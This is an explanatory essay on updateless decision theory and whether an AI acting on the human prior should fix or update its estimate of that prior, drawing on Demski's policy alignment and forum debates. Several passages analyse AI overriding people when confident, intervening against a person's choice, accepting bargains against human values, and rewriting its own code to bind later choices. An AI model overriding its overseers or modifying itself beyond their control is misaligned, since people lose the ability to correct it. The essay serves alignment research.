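# Should an updateless AI fix or update its estimate of the human prior?

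## Updateless decisions and the human prior

Updateless decision theory is a theory of rational choice in which an agent picks one complete plan at the outset, judging plans by its starting probabilities, and keeps to that plan whatever it later observes. Researchers developed the theory for situations in which others can predict an agent's choices, and many of them wanted to know how an advanced AI should decide. They usually take the starting probabilities as given. This is a large assumption for an AI meant to act on human beliefs, because nobody can write down exactly what those beliefs are.

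Suppose the designers of an updateless AI have narrowed human beliefs down to two candidate descriptions, P1 and P2. They cannot tell which is right, but the AI will be able to after studying people for a while. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski, 2024) poses roughly this case. The designers must decide now whether to give the AI a permanent compromise, such as an equally weighted average of P1 and P2, or let it switch to whichever one it finds to be right. An updateless agent gets its advantages from refusing to revise the probabilities it uses to make decisions, so although letting it switch seems sensible, it is not obvious why this revision should be an exception.

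### The updateless rule

A *prior* is the set of probabilities an agent assigns before it takes any evidence into account. A *branch* is one of the courses events could take according to the prior, including courses that turn out not to happen. A *policy* is a complete plan, which specifies what to do after each possible observation. To compare policies the agent also needs a utility function, which gives each branch a number for how good it is. The updateless rule is then to choose the policy with the highest expected utility under the prior:

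$$\pi^{*} = \arg\max_{\pi} \sum_{b} P(b \mid \pi)\, U(b)$$

Here P(b | π) is the prior probability of branch b if the agent follows policy π, and U(b) is the utility of that branch. When the agent makes an observation, it looks up the action the chosen policy prescribes and takes it.

An *updateful* agent works differently. It waits for an observation o, revises its probabilities, and chooses the action a that does best by the revised ones:

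$$a^{*} = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{b} P(b \mid o, a)\, U(b)$$

Conditioning on o removes every branch in which the agent would have seen something else, while the updateless sum includes those branches.

Updateless decision theory goes back to Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). Dai asks the reader to imagine being a program that knows its own source code, receives its memories and sensory data as input, and must return an output. The program compares what each possible output would lead to in every world it cares about. Worlds that never give it that input and do not depend on its output don't affect the comparison, so the program doesn't need to set their probabilities to zero and rescale the rest.

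People now call this first version UDT 1.0. It looks for the best single output for the input at hand, and Dai had assumed that a series of such choices would add up to the best overall plan. In February 2010 Dai published a correction after finding an apparent counterexample. Choosing outputs one at a time can fail when the choices need to be coordinated. Suppose an agent will face one of two situations, and a predictor pays it $10 if it would choose A in both, $5 if it would choose B in both, and nothing if its choices would differ. An agent that considers one situation at a time, and expects to choose B in the other, will choose B and get $5. An agent that compares whole policies will choose A in both situations and get $10. The corrected version, UDT 1.1, compares whole policies, and it is what later writers generally mean by an updateless agent. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless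 Decision Theory*, wrote it as an algorithm that computes the expected utility of every mapping from inputs to outputs before any input arrives, keeps the best mapping, and applies it from then on.

Nobody could run this algorithm on a problem of realistic size. The number of policies grows doubly exponentially, according to *UDT1.01* (2024), a post that reviews the theory's history. An agent that receives one of two observations and chooses between two actions at each of ten steps has more than 10³⁰⁰ policies to compare. The formula is a standard of correct choice, and the arguments about fixing or updating are mostly about what that standard should be.

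### Counterfactual mugging

*Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009) presents the standard test case. Omega, a stock character in this literature who predicts choices reliably and never lies, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega pays the agent $10,000, but only if Omega predicts that the agent would have paid the $100 after tails. The coin has landed tails, and the agent, who will never meet Omega again, must decide whether to pay.

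By the prior, a policy of paying is worth

0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950,

and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. Once the agent takes the tails into account, paying is simply a loss of $100. An updateless agent pays and an updateful one refuses, though they agree on every fact about the coin, the money and Omega.

The reward is large enough that paying is the better choice under a wide range of priors. If the prior gives heads a probability p, paying has the higher expected value when 10,000p is more than 100(1 − p), which is when p is above 1/101, or just under one percent. Below that, the updateless agent also refuses. Whether to pay therefore depends on the prior as well as the rule, and an agent whose prior already included the result of the toss would keep its money.

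The argument for paying Omega is that, before the toss, the agent would have wanted to be the kind of agent that pays, though many people find it absurd to pay for a benefit that can no longer arrive. The entry *Updateless Decision Theory* on LessWrong, the forum where most of this work appeared, uses this argument against the two most common rival theories: causal decision theory, which ranks actions by what they cause, and evidential decision theory, which ranks them by what they are evidence for. Agents that follow either theory refuse to pay when Omega asks, yet they would have seen the value of agreeing if asked beforehand. They lack *dynamic consistency*, which means never wanting to depart from a plan one chose earlier. An AI without it has a reason to rewrite itself, and its designers may not be able to foresee the result.

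The same structure can arise without a near-perfect predictor. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes a card game in which Alice draws a high or a low card at random and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. If she shows a low card, she loses nothing. But if she always shows low cards and Bob can reason about her, he will infer that a hidden card is high, and she will lose a full dollar. Always showing low cards therefore costs her 50 cents on average. If she never shows a card, Bob's probability stays at one half and she loses 25 cents each time. To keep a high card secret, she has to hide low cards too, even though showing one would reduce her loss in that round to zero.

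These examples persuaded many people on LessWrong, but others, including Dai, have doubts. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, Dai was no longer sure that the theory is on the right track and listed seven problems it had raised or left open. The question of whether to fix or update the estimate of the human prior arises for those who think the theory is at least partly right.

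### What an updateless agent does with evidence

An updateless agent still uses what it observes, because the policy it adopts takes observations as inputs. If its policy is "Carry an umbrella if it is raining, otherwise leave it at home", it will check the weather. The name "updateless" can suggest that the agent ignores what it sees. One commenter under Nesov's post read the theory that way, and another replied that it does not stop an agent from doing different things in different circumstances.

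In a worked example from Dai's founding post, an urn holds five red and five white balls, and before each draw an AI must state the probability that the next ball is red. It earns a higher score for more accurate probabilities. The policy with the highest expected score is to state the share of red balls among those still in the urn, which is 1/2 at the start and 4/9 after one red ball has been drawn. An updateful agent would give the same probabilities, but the updateless agent reaches them without revising the distribution it used to judge the policies.

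An updateless agent's best policy is to act as an updateful agent would if its response to each observation affects only the branches in which it makes that observation. The updateless sum then splits into one term for each observation, equal to the prior probability of that observation times the expected utility of the response to it. The agent maximises the total by maximising each term, and the prior probability doesn't affect which response is best. Counterfactual mugging breaks the condition because the payoff after heads depends on what the agent would do after tails.

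Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, add that an agent that selects policies can always imitate one that conditions on its observations, but the reverse is not always possible.

Choosing a whole policy is not enough to make an agent pay, however, because the decision also depends on the probability distribution it uses to score policies. If that distribution is already updated on tails, paying scores minus $100 and the agent refuses. For this reason, *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) prefers the word "updatelessness" to "policy selection".

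### Three things to fix or update

When an AI is supposed to decide using human beliefs, "fixed" and "updated" can each refer to any of three parts of its design, which are easy to confuse.

The action can vary with the evidence under either kind of theory, as the urn example shows. Nobody in this debate proposes an AI that does the same thing whatever it observes.

The theories differ in how they treat the distribution the agent uses to score policies. An updateful agent replaces it after each observation, while an updateless agent keeps it fixed.

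That distribution includes an estimate of the human prior. With two candidates, P1 and P2, the simplest scoring distribution is a weighted average, w × P1 + (1 − w) × P2, where w expresses how strongly the designers favour P1. If w never changes, the AI decides by a *fixed mixture*. But w could also move to 1 or 0 as the AI learns about people, while P1 and P2 stay the same. The AI would then have updated only on which prior is the human one.

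These designs can behave differently when Omega tosses its coin. Suppose the probability of heads is 0.5 under P1 and 0.005 under P2, and each candidate prior gets half the weight. Paying then has an expected value of $4,950 under P1. Under P2 it is 0.005 × $10,000 − 0.995 × $100, a loss of $49.50. The average of the two is a gain of $2,450.25. The coin lands tails, and Omega asks for the $100.

| Design | Before the AI learns which candidate is right | After it learns that P2 is right |
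|---|---|---|
| Updateful about everything | Refuses | Refuses |
| Updateless, with a fixed mixture | Pays | Pays |
| Updateless about the coin, updateful about the human prior | Pays | Refuses |

The designs in the last two rows both ignore the tails when they score policies, but they differ over a fact about people. The AI in the last row refuses because the people it serves would never have liked the bet. It would have kept paying if it had learned that P1 was right.

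The middle row depends on the assumption that, in the mixture, a discovery about people's beliefs is no evidence about the coin. Designers could instead link the two, so that the coin really is weighted in the branches where P2 is right. The policy "pay if P1 is right, refuse if P2 is" would then be worth half of $4,950, or $2,475, which is more than paying in every case. An AI with a fixed mixture would adopt that policy and behave like the AI in the last row. Whether fixing and updating lead to different behavior therefore depends on what each candidate implies about the branches where the other is right.

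### The human prior and present beliefs

For an updateless agent, the relevant human beliefs are the human prior rather than what people think today. The human prior consists of the probabilities, before the evidence in question, by which people would judge what the AI should do. After the toss, everyone present believes that the coin landed tails, but their prior for the toss is still even odds. An AI that scored policies by their current belief would refuse to pay Omega. An AI that kept copying people's current opinions would be indirectly updateful, because its scoring distribution would shift whenever they learned something.

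The human prior can include some knowledge. In counterfactual mugging, it includes the fairness of the coin and the honesty of Omega, but not the result of the toss. Somebody has to decide what to include, and Demski regards the step from a described situation to a sensible prior as important and worth studying in its own right. If the prior is too broad, the AI would make sacrifices for the sake of worlds that people do not believe in, while if it contains too much knowledge, the AI would turn down bargains that people would gladly have endorsed.

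Demski's earlier proposal, policy alignment, is that an AI should choose what people would prefer according to their own probabilities. Demski (2018) acknowledges in *Policy Alignment* that the AI would still need beliefs of its own to estimate those probabilities. It can revise these beliefs continually without changing the distribution it uses to score policies. The designers must choose whether what the AI learns about people should change that distribution.

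The AI's target is also less clear than the talk of two candidates suggests. Demski first describes the case as uncertainty about "our own beliefs", then calls that description subtly wrong and prefers to speak of uncertainty about which beliefs we endorse as a standard. A perfect record of what people believed might not settle which beliefs they endorse. For example, someone who thinks tails is "due" after a run of heads may well not want an AI to act on that belief.

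## Why an AI might decide by human beliefs instead of its own

The case for giving an AI the human prior began as a criticism of *value learning*, in which an AI works out what people want, often from their behavior, and tries to bring it about. In a conversation with the researcher Stuart Armstrong, Demski claimed that an AI could do this and still not be fully aligned with the person it served. Armstrong asked for examples, and *Policy Alignment* gives three. They all depend on the fact that an AI needs probabilities as well as a utility function to choose an action. A value learner uses its own probabilities.

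### One formula, two sets of beliefs

Suppose a robot is helping a perfectly rational person, whose probabilities are P_H and whose utility function is U_H. The robot is in some epistemic state e, which covers everything it has observed and worked out so far. Write R(e) = a for the proposition that the robot takes action a when it is in that state. Demski's proposal, policy alignment, is that the robot should take the action

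$$a^{*} = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{s} P_H(s \mid R(e)=a)\, U_H(s)$$

where s ranges over complete descriptions of the world. A value learner with probabilities P_R takes the action

$$a^{*} = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{s} P_R(s \mid R(e)=a)\, U_H(s)$$

Neither formula conditions on e. In policy alignment, the robot judges an action a by how good the person would expect things to be if the robot did a whenever it was in state e, without first adding its own knowledge to the person's. This is the updateless rule with the person in place of the agent's earlier self. A policy-aligned AI therefore avoids decisions that the person would want to prevent.

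Demski compares policy alignment with the strongest possible value learner, one that knows U_H perfectly and is updateless, so updating can't explain its failures. The two designs differ only in whose probabilities they use. With policy alignment, the AI also doesn't have to separate what people believe from what they want, which is hard because different combinations of probabilities and utilities can lead to the same choices.

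### Knowing too much

The first example is a counterfactual mugging in which Omega uses a digit of pi instead of a coin. The AI's prior includes the first million digits, because it came with a database of theorems that contains them. The person knows at most a hundred digits, and Omega picks a digit that the AI knows but the person doesn't.

The person thinks the two outcomes are equally likely, so with the earlier stakes of $100 against $10,000, they value a policy of paying at $4,950. The AI knows that the digit came out the wrong way, so it values the same policy at minus $100. If Omega approaches the AI, the AI will refuse to pay, and the person will wish it had agreed. If Omega approaches the person, the AI may try to stop them from paying.

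If an AI's policy is to stop the person from handing over the $100, Omega will never pay the $10,000. By the person's probabilities, that policy turns an expected gain of $4,950 into nothing. This is why a person who knows that the AI knows the digit could still want it to stay out. A commenter under the post found this odd and thought the AI should step in if it can see that someone is about to lose money.

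Demski concedes that this won't persuade anyone who already thinks one should refuse Omega, and offers them another problem. Omega puts either $10 or $1,000 in a box, and the AI can press a button to take all the money or half of it. Omega puts in $1,000 if it predicts that the AI will take half, and $10 otherwise. Omega's prediction method is so simple that a short proof, already in the AI's database, shows what Omega will do.

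The value learner therefore knows what is in the box. Taking half of a known sum is worse than taking all of it, so it takes everything, and it gets $10. A person who hasn't seen the proof, and who expects the prediction to match the choice, would compare $500 for taking half with $10 for taking all. A policy-aligned AI that used this person's beliefs would take half. (Demski's comment actually has it taking "all the money", and a commenter asked whether this should be "half", which is what the argument needs.)

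The commenter objected that the example is incoherent because Omega's action depends on the AI's, so a proof of either action is also a proof of the other, and the AI has nothing left to decide. If the proof is not in the prior, they argued, a value learner with a good decision theory can also get the $500. Demski replied that the AI may not recognise the connection, for instance if Omega reasons from different axioms. The AI could then be certain of the prediction but unsure of its own choice, and could no longer treat the two as correlated.

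This reply saves the example but doesn't answer the commenter's second point, which is that designers could remove the one database item that causes the trouble. Demski agrees that this would work if the AI kept enough other knowledge to understand the problem, and he calls finding such a prior the problem of constructing a "thin prior". The human prior is supposed to be a prior of this kind, but it works here only because the person hasn't read the proof. Someone who had read it would also want the AI to take everything, and would also end up with $10.

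### Knowing too little

Designers might respond by excluding from the prior any knowledge that people lack. At the extreme, they could use something like the Solomonoff distribution, which assigns some weight to every world a computer program could generate, and more weight to worlds with shorter programs. Such a prior contains no information specific to our world.

Demski's second example is a bargain that an updateless AI might accept. Some strange world could have a shorter program than ours and so a higher prior probability. Suppose its inhabitants are Omegas, who offer to maximise human utility in their own world if the AI will pursue alien values in most others, including on Earth. If the prior gives their world a hundred times the weight of ours, the AI will accept any deal that gains more than one unit of utility there for every hundred lost here. Seeing Earth doesn't change those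 weights. A policy-aligned AI would make the bargain only if people approved of it. Demski doesn't think this scenario is likely, but finds it plausible that some weird worlds would outweigh ours.

Demski's later post, *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness*, has a simpler version, in which a prior gives a 50 percent chance of ending up on Earth and a 50 percent chance of ending up in Lizard World. The lizards value updateful behavior for its own sake, and they richly reward anyone whose policy is to act that way everywhere else. An updateless agent on Earth with this prior would otherwise pay Omega in counterfactual muggings, but it refuses whenever the fictional lizards offer more.

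One commenter asked why this is a special problem for updateless agents, since an ordinary Bayesian might also start out convinced that a god will reward people after death for never eating apples, and so never eat one. Demski accepts the parallel but thinks the problem is worse for updateless agents. An updateful agent lowers the probability of such hypotheses when the evidence goes against them, and its designers can correct its expectations with feedback. An updateless agent weighs the lizards by their prior probability alone, which no later evidence or feedback changes. Preferring simple hypotheses may not help much, since "lizards reward this behavior in every world" is short to state and doesn't need to mention Earth.

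An imagined critic in the same post concludes that the AI should use "exactly our own prior". This is reasonable given the examples so far, but they don't quite establish it. They show that an updateless AI can go wrong with a prior that includes too much or too little, but other priors between these extremes might do as well as the human one.

### Disagreeing with no time to test

In Demski's third example, the AI and people disagree about one plan, though neither knows more overall. Given the evidence so far, the AI expects the plan to have many good consequences, while people expect it to have many bad ones. The AI must decide before there is time to find out who is right. Other branches don't matter here, so the example should make sense even to readers who reject updateless reasoning altogether.

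Suppose the plan is worth 100 if it works and −1,000 if it fails. An AI that puts the chance of failure at 1 percent values the plan at 99 − 10 = 89, while people who put the chance at 30 percent value the plan at 70 − 300 = −230. The value learner therefore goes ahead, but the policy-aligned AI doesn't because it decides by the people's estimate.

This is a real conflict only if people also distrust the AI's judgment. The policy alignment formula uses people's probabilities for what happens if the AI goes ahead *in state e*, which includes the AI's analysis and confidence. People who think the AI is nearly always right when it is this sure would want it to go ahead, even if they would have rejected the plan on their own.

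Demski anticipates the objection that people want to be involved in big decisions about their future, so a value learner that understood them would have set up safeguards against such a standoff. That may be right, but it assumes the value learner foresaw the standoff. If it didn't, it can override people whenever it is confident that they are making a mistake. A policy-aligned AI can be equally confident in its plan and still hold back, because it also expects people to want an AI that accepts correction. AI safety researchers call this property *corrigibility*. Demski hopes that policy alignment would encourage it but doesn't claim a guarantee.

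### The winning lottery ticket

The commenter who objected to the pi example also made the best case against the whole proposal. An AI that knows the winning lottery number should buy the ticket and, ideally, explain how it knows. But suppose it can't explain, perhaps because it found the number by running an enormous simulation. People who don't know what the AI knows would prefer that it save the money, even though they would be much happier if it ignored them and bought the ticket.

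On this view, people care about how things turn out, and their beliefs only help them predict that. An AI with the right utilities and an accurate prior would need nothing more. The commenter would call the problem solved if someone could produce such an AI, even if nobody could verify its prior and it couldn't explain itself. Demski's examples then look like cases where a poor prior or a poor decision theory makes an AI bad at maximising utility. The obvious remedy is to fix the prior or the decision theory, and human beliefs are an odd place to look for a better prior. Another commenter said the point of having an AI smarter than oneself is that it can achieve things one couldn't foresee.

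Demski replies that it depends on whether people think the AI is well calibrated about lotteries, meaning that when it is 90 percent sure of a number, that number wins about 90 percent of the time. If they do, they will like the policy of buying tickets when the AI is sure, and a policy-aligned AI will buy them. If they think its lottery beliefs are unreliable, they have no reason to want it to spend their money.

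A person needs only a little trust in the AI to want it to buy a lottery ticket it believes will win. Say a ticket costs $1, the prize is $1 million and there are ten million possible numbers. A person who thinks the AI does no better than chance expects to lose 90 cents, but one who thinks there is even a two-in-a-million chance that the AI is right expects to gain a dollar. Policy alignment would therefore leave the ticket unbought only if the person were close to sure that the AI didn't have the winning number, rather than merely unsure whether it did.

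The objection is stronger when mistakes do more harm. With the plan that loses 1,000 if it fails and gains 100 if it works, people will want the AI to go ahead only if they put the chance of failure below 1 in 11. If they distrust an AI that is right, policy alignment gives up a real benefit every time.

Demski accepts this drawback because he thinks the goal of alignment is an AI for which there is a good argument that people can trust it to have their interests in mind. A perfectly accurate prior would not by itself give people a reason to trust an AI. They might reasonably decide that it was overconfident and try to shut it down. If the AI could show them why its prior was right, they would want it to use that prior, so it would count as aligned in Demski's sense too.

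*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) later made this idea more exact. It says that one agent trusts another if, given the chance, it would not prefer to modify the other. By this definition, people trust an AI if they would have no cause to wish they had built it differently. The paper proves some results about when an updateless agent has no reason to modify itself, but the proofs use a single set of probabilities to evaluate both the original and the modified behavior. A person and a value learner each have their own set, which causes the disagreements in Demski's examples.

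The two sides turned out to be closer than they first appeared. The commenter agreed that an accurate prior on its own doesn't seem practically achievable, and favored something like policy alignment for practical reasons. Both would reject an AI that acts on confident beliefs nobody can check, but they differ over whether the ideal AI would need to be checked. Because designers have to choose a prior before they know which one is accurate, they can't follow an instruction to use the accurate one. They can instead use the prior they have good reason to trust, which is very close to what Demski proposes.

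Another commenter suggested a compromise. If forced to choose a design immediately, they would build an AI that uses its own beliefs to maximise human utility but asks for clarification when its choice differs too much from the policy-aligned one. This handles the lottery well because the AI can ask. But it doesn't settle what the AI should do when there is no time for an answer, and the AI still has to estimate human beliefs to know when to ask.

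### Are human beliefs good enough?

People are wrong about many things, and an AI that shared all their mistakes would not be very useful. Demski thinks this objection is "somewhat true and somewhat not".

Part of the answer is that a policy chosen by a fixed prior can respond to evidence, as with the urn in the previous section. Suppose people think there is a 10 percent chance that a patient is ill. Treatment is worth 100 if the patient is ill and −20 if not, so treating without further evidence has an expected value of 10 − 18 = −8. The AI can run a scan that people believe flags 90 percent of ill patients and 10 percent of healthy ones. Treating only if the scan is positive has an expected value of 0.1 × 0.9 × 100 − 0.9 × 0.1 × 20 = 7.2, so the AI will treat a patient after a positive scan, even though people would not have treated that patient before it.

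The AI learns from the scan because people already believed the scan was informative. If they had thought it flagged half of all patients at random, the same policy would have scored 5 − 9 = −4, and the AI would have ignored the result. The AI could still look up the scan's record on thousands of earlier patients, provided people would find such a record convincing. How people would learn matters more than their starting opinions. Demski asks whether we are "capable of learning almost anything eventually". Someone who thinks we are has less to fear from the human prior. But no record will help if people give a possibility zero probability, or if they would misread the evidence however much of it they saw.

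An updateless AI should also ignore good evidence in some situations. Demski and colleagues describe a counterfactual mugging with a biased coin, where every degree of bias is equally likely beforehand. Omega asks for $10 after heads, and after tails it gives the agent $100 if it predicts the agent would have paid. Before the real toss, Omega shows the agent some practice tosses. If Omega predicts only what the agent would do after seeing those particular tosses, the agent should use them to estimate the bias, and pay if the chance of heads is below 10/11. If Omega instead averages its prediction over all the practice tosses the agent might have seen, the agent should pay regardless of what it saw. An AI using the human prior would learn from the tosses only in the first version, and by that prior it would be right in both.

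Demski also answers that if a person trusts an algorithm's beliefs more than their own, the AI can use the algorithm's beliefs, because the person would prefer that. This trust can be conditional, as long as the AI can check the conditions. Demski gives the example of a manager who can state everyday problems at work precisely and trusts a planning program to solve them. The AI runs the program and reports the answers. If the manager suspects that the program finds plans that fit the stated problem but cause trouble elsewhere, the AI won't use it. The AI can also search through far more plans than a person could, so it can do things nobody would have thought of while still judging them by human beliefs.

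A commenter doubted that this works, because the AI has to give a specific answer, and by the person's present beliefs any specific answer to a hard problem is probably wrong. We could let the AI treat "tell me the right answer" as a single action, but then it is hard to see why "do the right thing" shouldn't be one too, and allowing that would bring back the unchecked optimisation the proposal was meant to avoid. Demski promised to try to write up a proof.

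A possible reply comes from the formula, which measures how good things would be if the AI answered, say, 4,817 in a state where the trusted program had just produced that number. It doesn't measure how likely 4,817 is to be the answer. A person who trusts the program gives that outcome a high score without having any idea what the answer is. The same reasoning doesn't apply to "Do the right thing", because people don't already trust any program to output the right thing.

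This reply assumes that people have beliefs about the states the AI could be in, but often they won't. An advanced AI may respond to huge streams of data, parts of which mean nothing to any human. Demski suggests that the AI choose among compact descriptions of its policy that people could judge, but isn't satisfied with this idea. A short computer program can still be beyond human understanding, and it is unclear what would make a simplified description correct.

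Human mistakes about whom to trust also remain a problem. Demski grants that a person may easily be wrong about which programs are reliable, and thinks an AI could do a little better than accepting such mistakes, though perhaps not in a way that solves the basic problem. The replies address ignorance much better than bad judgment, because a policy-aligned AI can know far more than people do but can't have better standards of evidence than they have or would come to accept.

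### The AI's beliefs about people

A policy-aligned AI still needs its own beliefs to estimate human ones, so the dangerous disagreements could return. Demski thinks the danger is smaller, because the AI uses its own beliefs only to work out what people believe and want. An AI that is wrong about the plan will still leave it alone if it knows that people would strongly object, so it has to be wrong about people to do harm.

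Suppose P1 and P2, the two candidates from the previous section, put the plan's chance of failure at 1 percent and 30 percent respectively. If the AI gives P1 a weight of w, it values the plan at 89w − 230(1 − w), which is positive when w is above about 0.72. An AI that starts at w = 0.8 will go ahead. If it later learns that P2 is the human prior, it will stop only if its designers let w change.

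Demski's formula doesn't settle this, because it refers to P_H as if the AI already had it. In the comments, Wei Dai asked whether probabilities are objective or only express how much one cares about each possible world, and doubted that his own prior contained anything he would want an AI to use uncritically. Demski replied that a person who knows they are confused about such things should expect some philosophical arguments to change their mind. An AI using that person's prior would take this into account, and might work hard to find those arguments. But Demski accepted updateless decision theory only in part, and was not sure that people should think their own prior contains anything worth locking in forever.

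## The case for fixing the estimate in advance

The designers could fix the AI's estimate of the human prior in either of two ways. They could pick the candidate they think most likely to be right and give the AI that one alone, or they could give it every candidate, each with a permanent weight. With weights wᵢ, the AI chooses

$$\pi^{*} = \arg\max_{\pi} \sum_{i} w_i \, E_{P_i}[U \mid \pi]$$

where the expectation is the expected utility of policy π according to candidate Pᵢ. Freezing a single guess amounts to setting one weight to 1 and the others to 0.

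A single guess is hard to defend, so the strongest case for fixing the estimate is for fixing a mixture of candidate priors. If the designers think P1 has a 60 percent chance of being the human prior and give the AI only P1, they discard their 40 percent doubt, and the AI would not use evidence that people actually hold P2. A fixed mixture keeps that doubt. It also needs no new decision theory, because weighting the candidates' expected utilities gives the same result as applying the updateless rule to the weighted average of their probabilities.

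### A fixed mixture can learn

An AI with fixed weights can still act on what it finds out about people. Demski's *Geometric UDT*, which he wrote a year after his defense of updating, begins with an example. Designers have narrowed human values to puppies or rainbows, at even odds. In rainbow-world, filling the universe with rainbows is worth 100 and filling it with puppies is worth nothing. In puppy-world, puppies are worth 90, because they are harder to make in large numbers, and rainbows are worth nothing. The AI can tell which world it is in within three seconds of starting up.

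| Policy | Value in rainbow-world | Value in puppy-world | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always make puppies | 0 | 90 | 45 |
| Always make rainbows | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Make whichever people don't value | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Make whichever people value | 100 | 90 | 95 |

The AI will make whatever people turn out to value, although the odds it uses to score policies stay at 50/50. An AI with a fixed guess that people value rainbows would score only 50.

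Fixing the estimate in advance doesn't require the designers to get the weights right. If they are 99 percent sure that humans value rainbows, following the evidence is worth 99.9, while always making rainbows is worth 99. The evidence can also be unreliable. Suppose the odds are even and the AI reads human values correctly a fraction r of the time in either world. Following the evidence is then worth 95r, which is more than the 50 from always making rainbows if r is above about 0.53.

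The example is about values, but Demski believes the same reasoning applies to uncertainty about the right prior. The updateless sum multiplies each branch's probability by its utility, so changing either one can have the same effect on the choice of policy.

The same can happen with the risky plan from the previous section. The plan is worth 89 under P1 and −230 under P2, and the AI gives P1 a weight of 0.8. Going ahead at once is worth 71.2 − 46 = 25.2. If the AI can first find out which prior people hold and go ahead only if it is P1, the plan is worth 0.8 × 89 = 71.2. The AI will therefore wait to find out, and drop the plan if people hold P2, without changing its weights. This works only if the plan's high value under P1 does not extend to the branches where people turn out to hold P2. The AI in the previous section went ahead regardless because its mixture did not link the plan's prospects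 to people's beliefs in this way.

A commenter under Demski's 2024 post made a similar point with an example about money. One of two envelopes contains $100, opening the other loses $10,000, and a long computation would show which is which. The AI's prior puts the $100 in whichever envelope the computation picks out. If the AI has time, it runs the computation and takes the $100. If it has to choose immediately, it leaves both envelopes alone, because opening one at random has an expected value of −$4,950. If its designers had instead guessed "left", the AI would open the left envelope immediately and have no reason to run the computation. The commenter could not see what updating the prior would add.

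In all these examples, the AI's response to what it observes doesn't affect other branches. Demski accepts that a fixed mixture learns when this is true, but he doubts that it always will be, because some candidates may also count what happens in branches where another candidate is right.

### Why an updating AI might bind itself

An AI that will later change the weights it gives to candidate priors may have a reason to prevent the change. In the first section's counterfactual mugging with two candidate priors, a policy of always paying was worth $2,450.25 under the equally weighted mixture, provided that a discovery about people was no evidence about the coin. Suppose Omega predicts what the AI will do after making that discovery. An AI that will refuse if it discovers that P2 is right will pay in only half the cases, so it expects to gain about $1,225. Before it studies anyone, it would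 give up almost another $1,225 to lose its ability to update.

If the mixture links the discovery to the coin, the incentive disappears, because an AI with fixed weights would also refuse after discovering P2. Judged by the mixture, then, building in an update never helps, because it either makes no difference or produces a policy that the AI would have had an incentive to avoid.

*UDT1.01 Essential Miscellanea* describes how an agent's early self will try to settle its later self's choices in advance if it can predict that it will regret them. An AI that lacks dynamic consistency therefore has a reason to rewrite itself.

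Many people conclude that if an AI would turn itself into an updateless agent, its designers should have built it that way. Yudkowsky and Soares make the related point that a theory which advises agents to abandon it as soon as possible is "not a strong candidate for the normative theory of rational choice". *FDT Does Not Endorse Itself in Asymmetric Games* quotes this passage and claims that their own theory, functional decision theory, fails the same test in a game between twins who can be either guard or inmate.

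*Pitfalls of Building UDT Agents* accepts that powerful agents would choose to stop updating for future decisions, but they would have no strong reason to undo the updates they have already made. Designers know a lot about which universe they live in, so an AI with a much broader prior than theirs will make sacrifices for worlds they know are not their own. The post recommends building AI that keeps updating at least until it is smarter and knows more than people do. To stop it from binding itself too early, designers could deny it the means to rewrite its own code, or try to build an AI that doesn't want to rewrite itself, perhaps because it trusts only its designers to make changes.

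This is a good objection to fixing something like the Solomonoff distribution. It is weaker against a mixture of human priors, which can include much of what people already know, and the post makes an exception for an AI whose prior is close enough to our own beliefs. But the designers are using a mixture because they don't know which candidate is close enough.

It is also unclear how far back an agent's commitments should go. *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* describes a week of conversations with updateless decision theorists that produced no agreed answer. On the strongest view, an agent should honor commitments it would have made before it existed, knowing nothing about the universe. The paper warns that an agent whose beliefs are mistaken enough may never find out. If its commitments also depend on its early beliefs about mathematics, it could follow a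 bad strategy forever because of an early mathematical error.

Updating doesn't entirely avoid this problem. As the same post points out, an updating agent that is free to rewrite itself might do so as soon as it is created, when it knows almost nothing. Designers who can't rule this out have a reason to choose the frozen beliefs for it.

There is also a simple argument for leaving decisions until later. Let V(a) be the value that the later self will put on action a. Then, by the early self's expectations,

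$$E\left[\max_a V(a)\right] \geq \max_a E[V(a)]$$

so letting the later self pick its favourite action is at least as good as picking one now. With the risky plan, the two sides are 71.2 and 25.2. The argument assumes that the early self trusts the later one's estimates. It can also fail against an opponent who can see a commitment made today but isn't clever enough to predict a choice made tomorrow.

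A fixed policy already gives the AI the benefit of waiting for any observation it has planned for. The policy may serve the AI badly when something happens that its earlier self never considered, which could include someone introducing a new idea to exploit the AI.

An AI can even revise its beliefs without losing dynamic consistency. *UDT1.01 Essential Miscellanea* explains an update rule due to Vanessa Kosoy under which the earlier and later selves always agree. After observing a history h, the agent revises its expectations about what comes next, but it also keeps a record of how likely h was and how much utility it expected from the branches without h. For a single environment, it scores a policy by

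$$P(h)\,E[U \mid h] + P(\neg h)\,E[U \mid \neg h]$$

which is the expected utility it started with, split into two parts. (Kosoy's agent considers a whole set of environments and plans for the worst.) An AI that updates like this is still carrying out a plan it could have made at the start, so defenders of fixing have no reason to object to it.

### Would an updateless agent leave itself alone?

The argument from self-modification would be much weaker if updateless agents wanted to rewrite themselves too. In *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness*, Demski wrote that he knew of no theorem showing they wouldn't, only a conjecture. He thought that an updateless agent with a broad prior probably would rewrite itself, out of ignorance. He argued that if he could see that such an agent has trouble learning, a rational agent could see it too.

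Lukas Finnveden thinks the conjecture is probably false. Finnveden's *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?* describes a case in which Alice and Bob each deploy a successor, and each successor can then pay $1 to send the other side $10. Alice follows evidential decision theory (EDT). She can deploy either a bot that never pays or an updateless agent, and she thinks Bob is equally likely to deploy either. She believes that two updateless successors would almost certainly make the same choice, but that her own choice of successor is no evidence about what Bob or his successor will do.

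An updateless successor would pay, because it calculates that paying is worth −$1 + 0.5 × $10 = $4 and refusing is worth about nothing. Its decision would be correlated with a decision on Bob's side, but Alice's own decision is not, so her chance of receiving $10 is the same whichever successor she deploys. The updateless one would just cost her an extra dollar, so she deploys the bot. Finnveden assumes that neither side can observe or predict the other's choice. If each could see what the other had deployed, the updateless successor would be much better.

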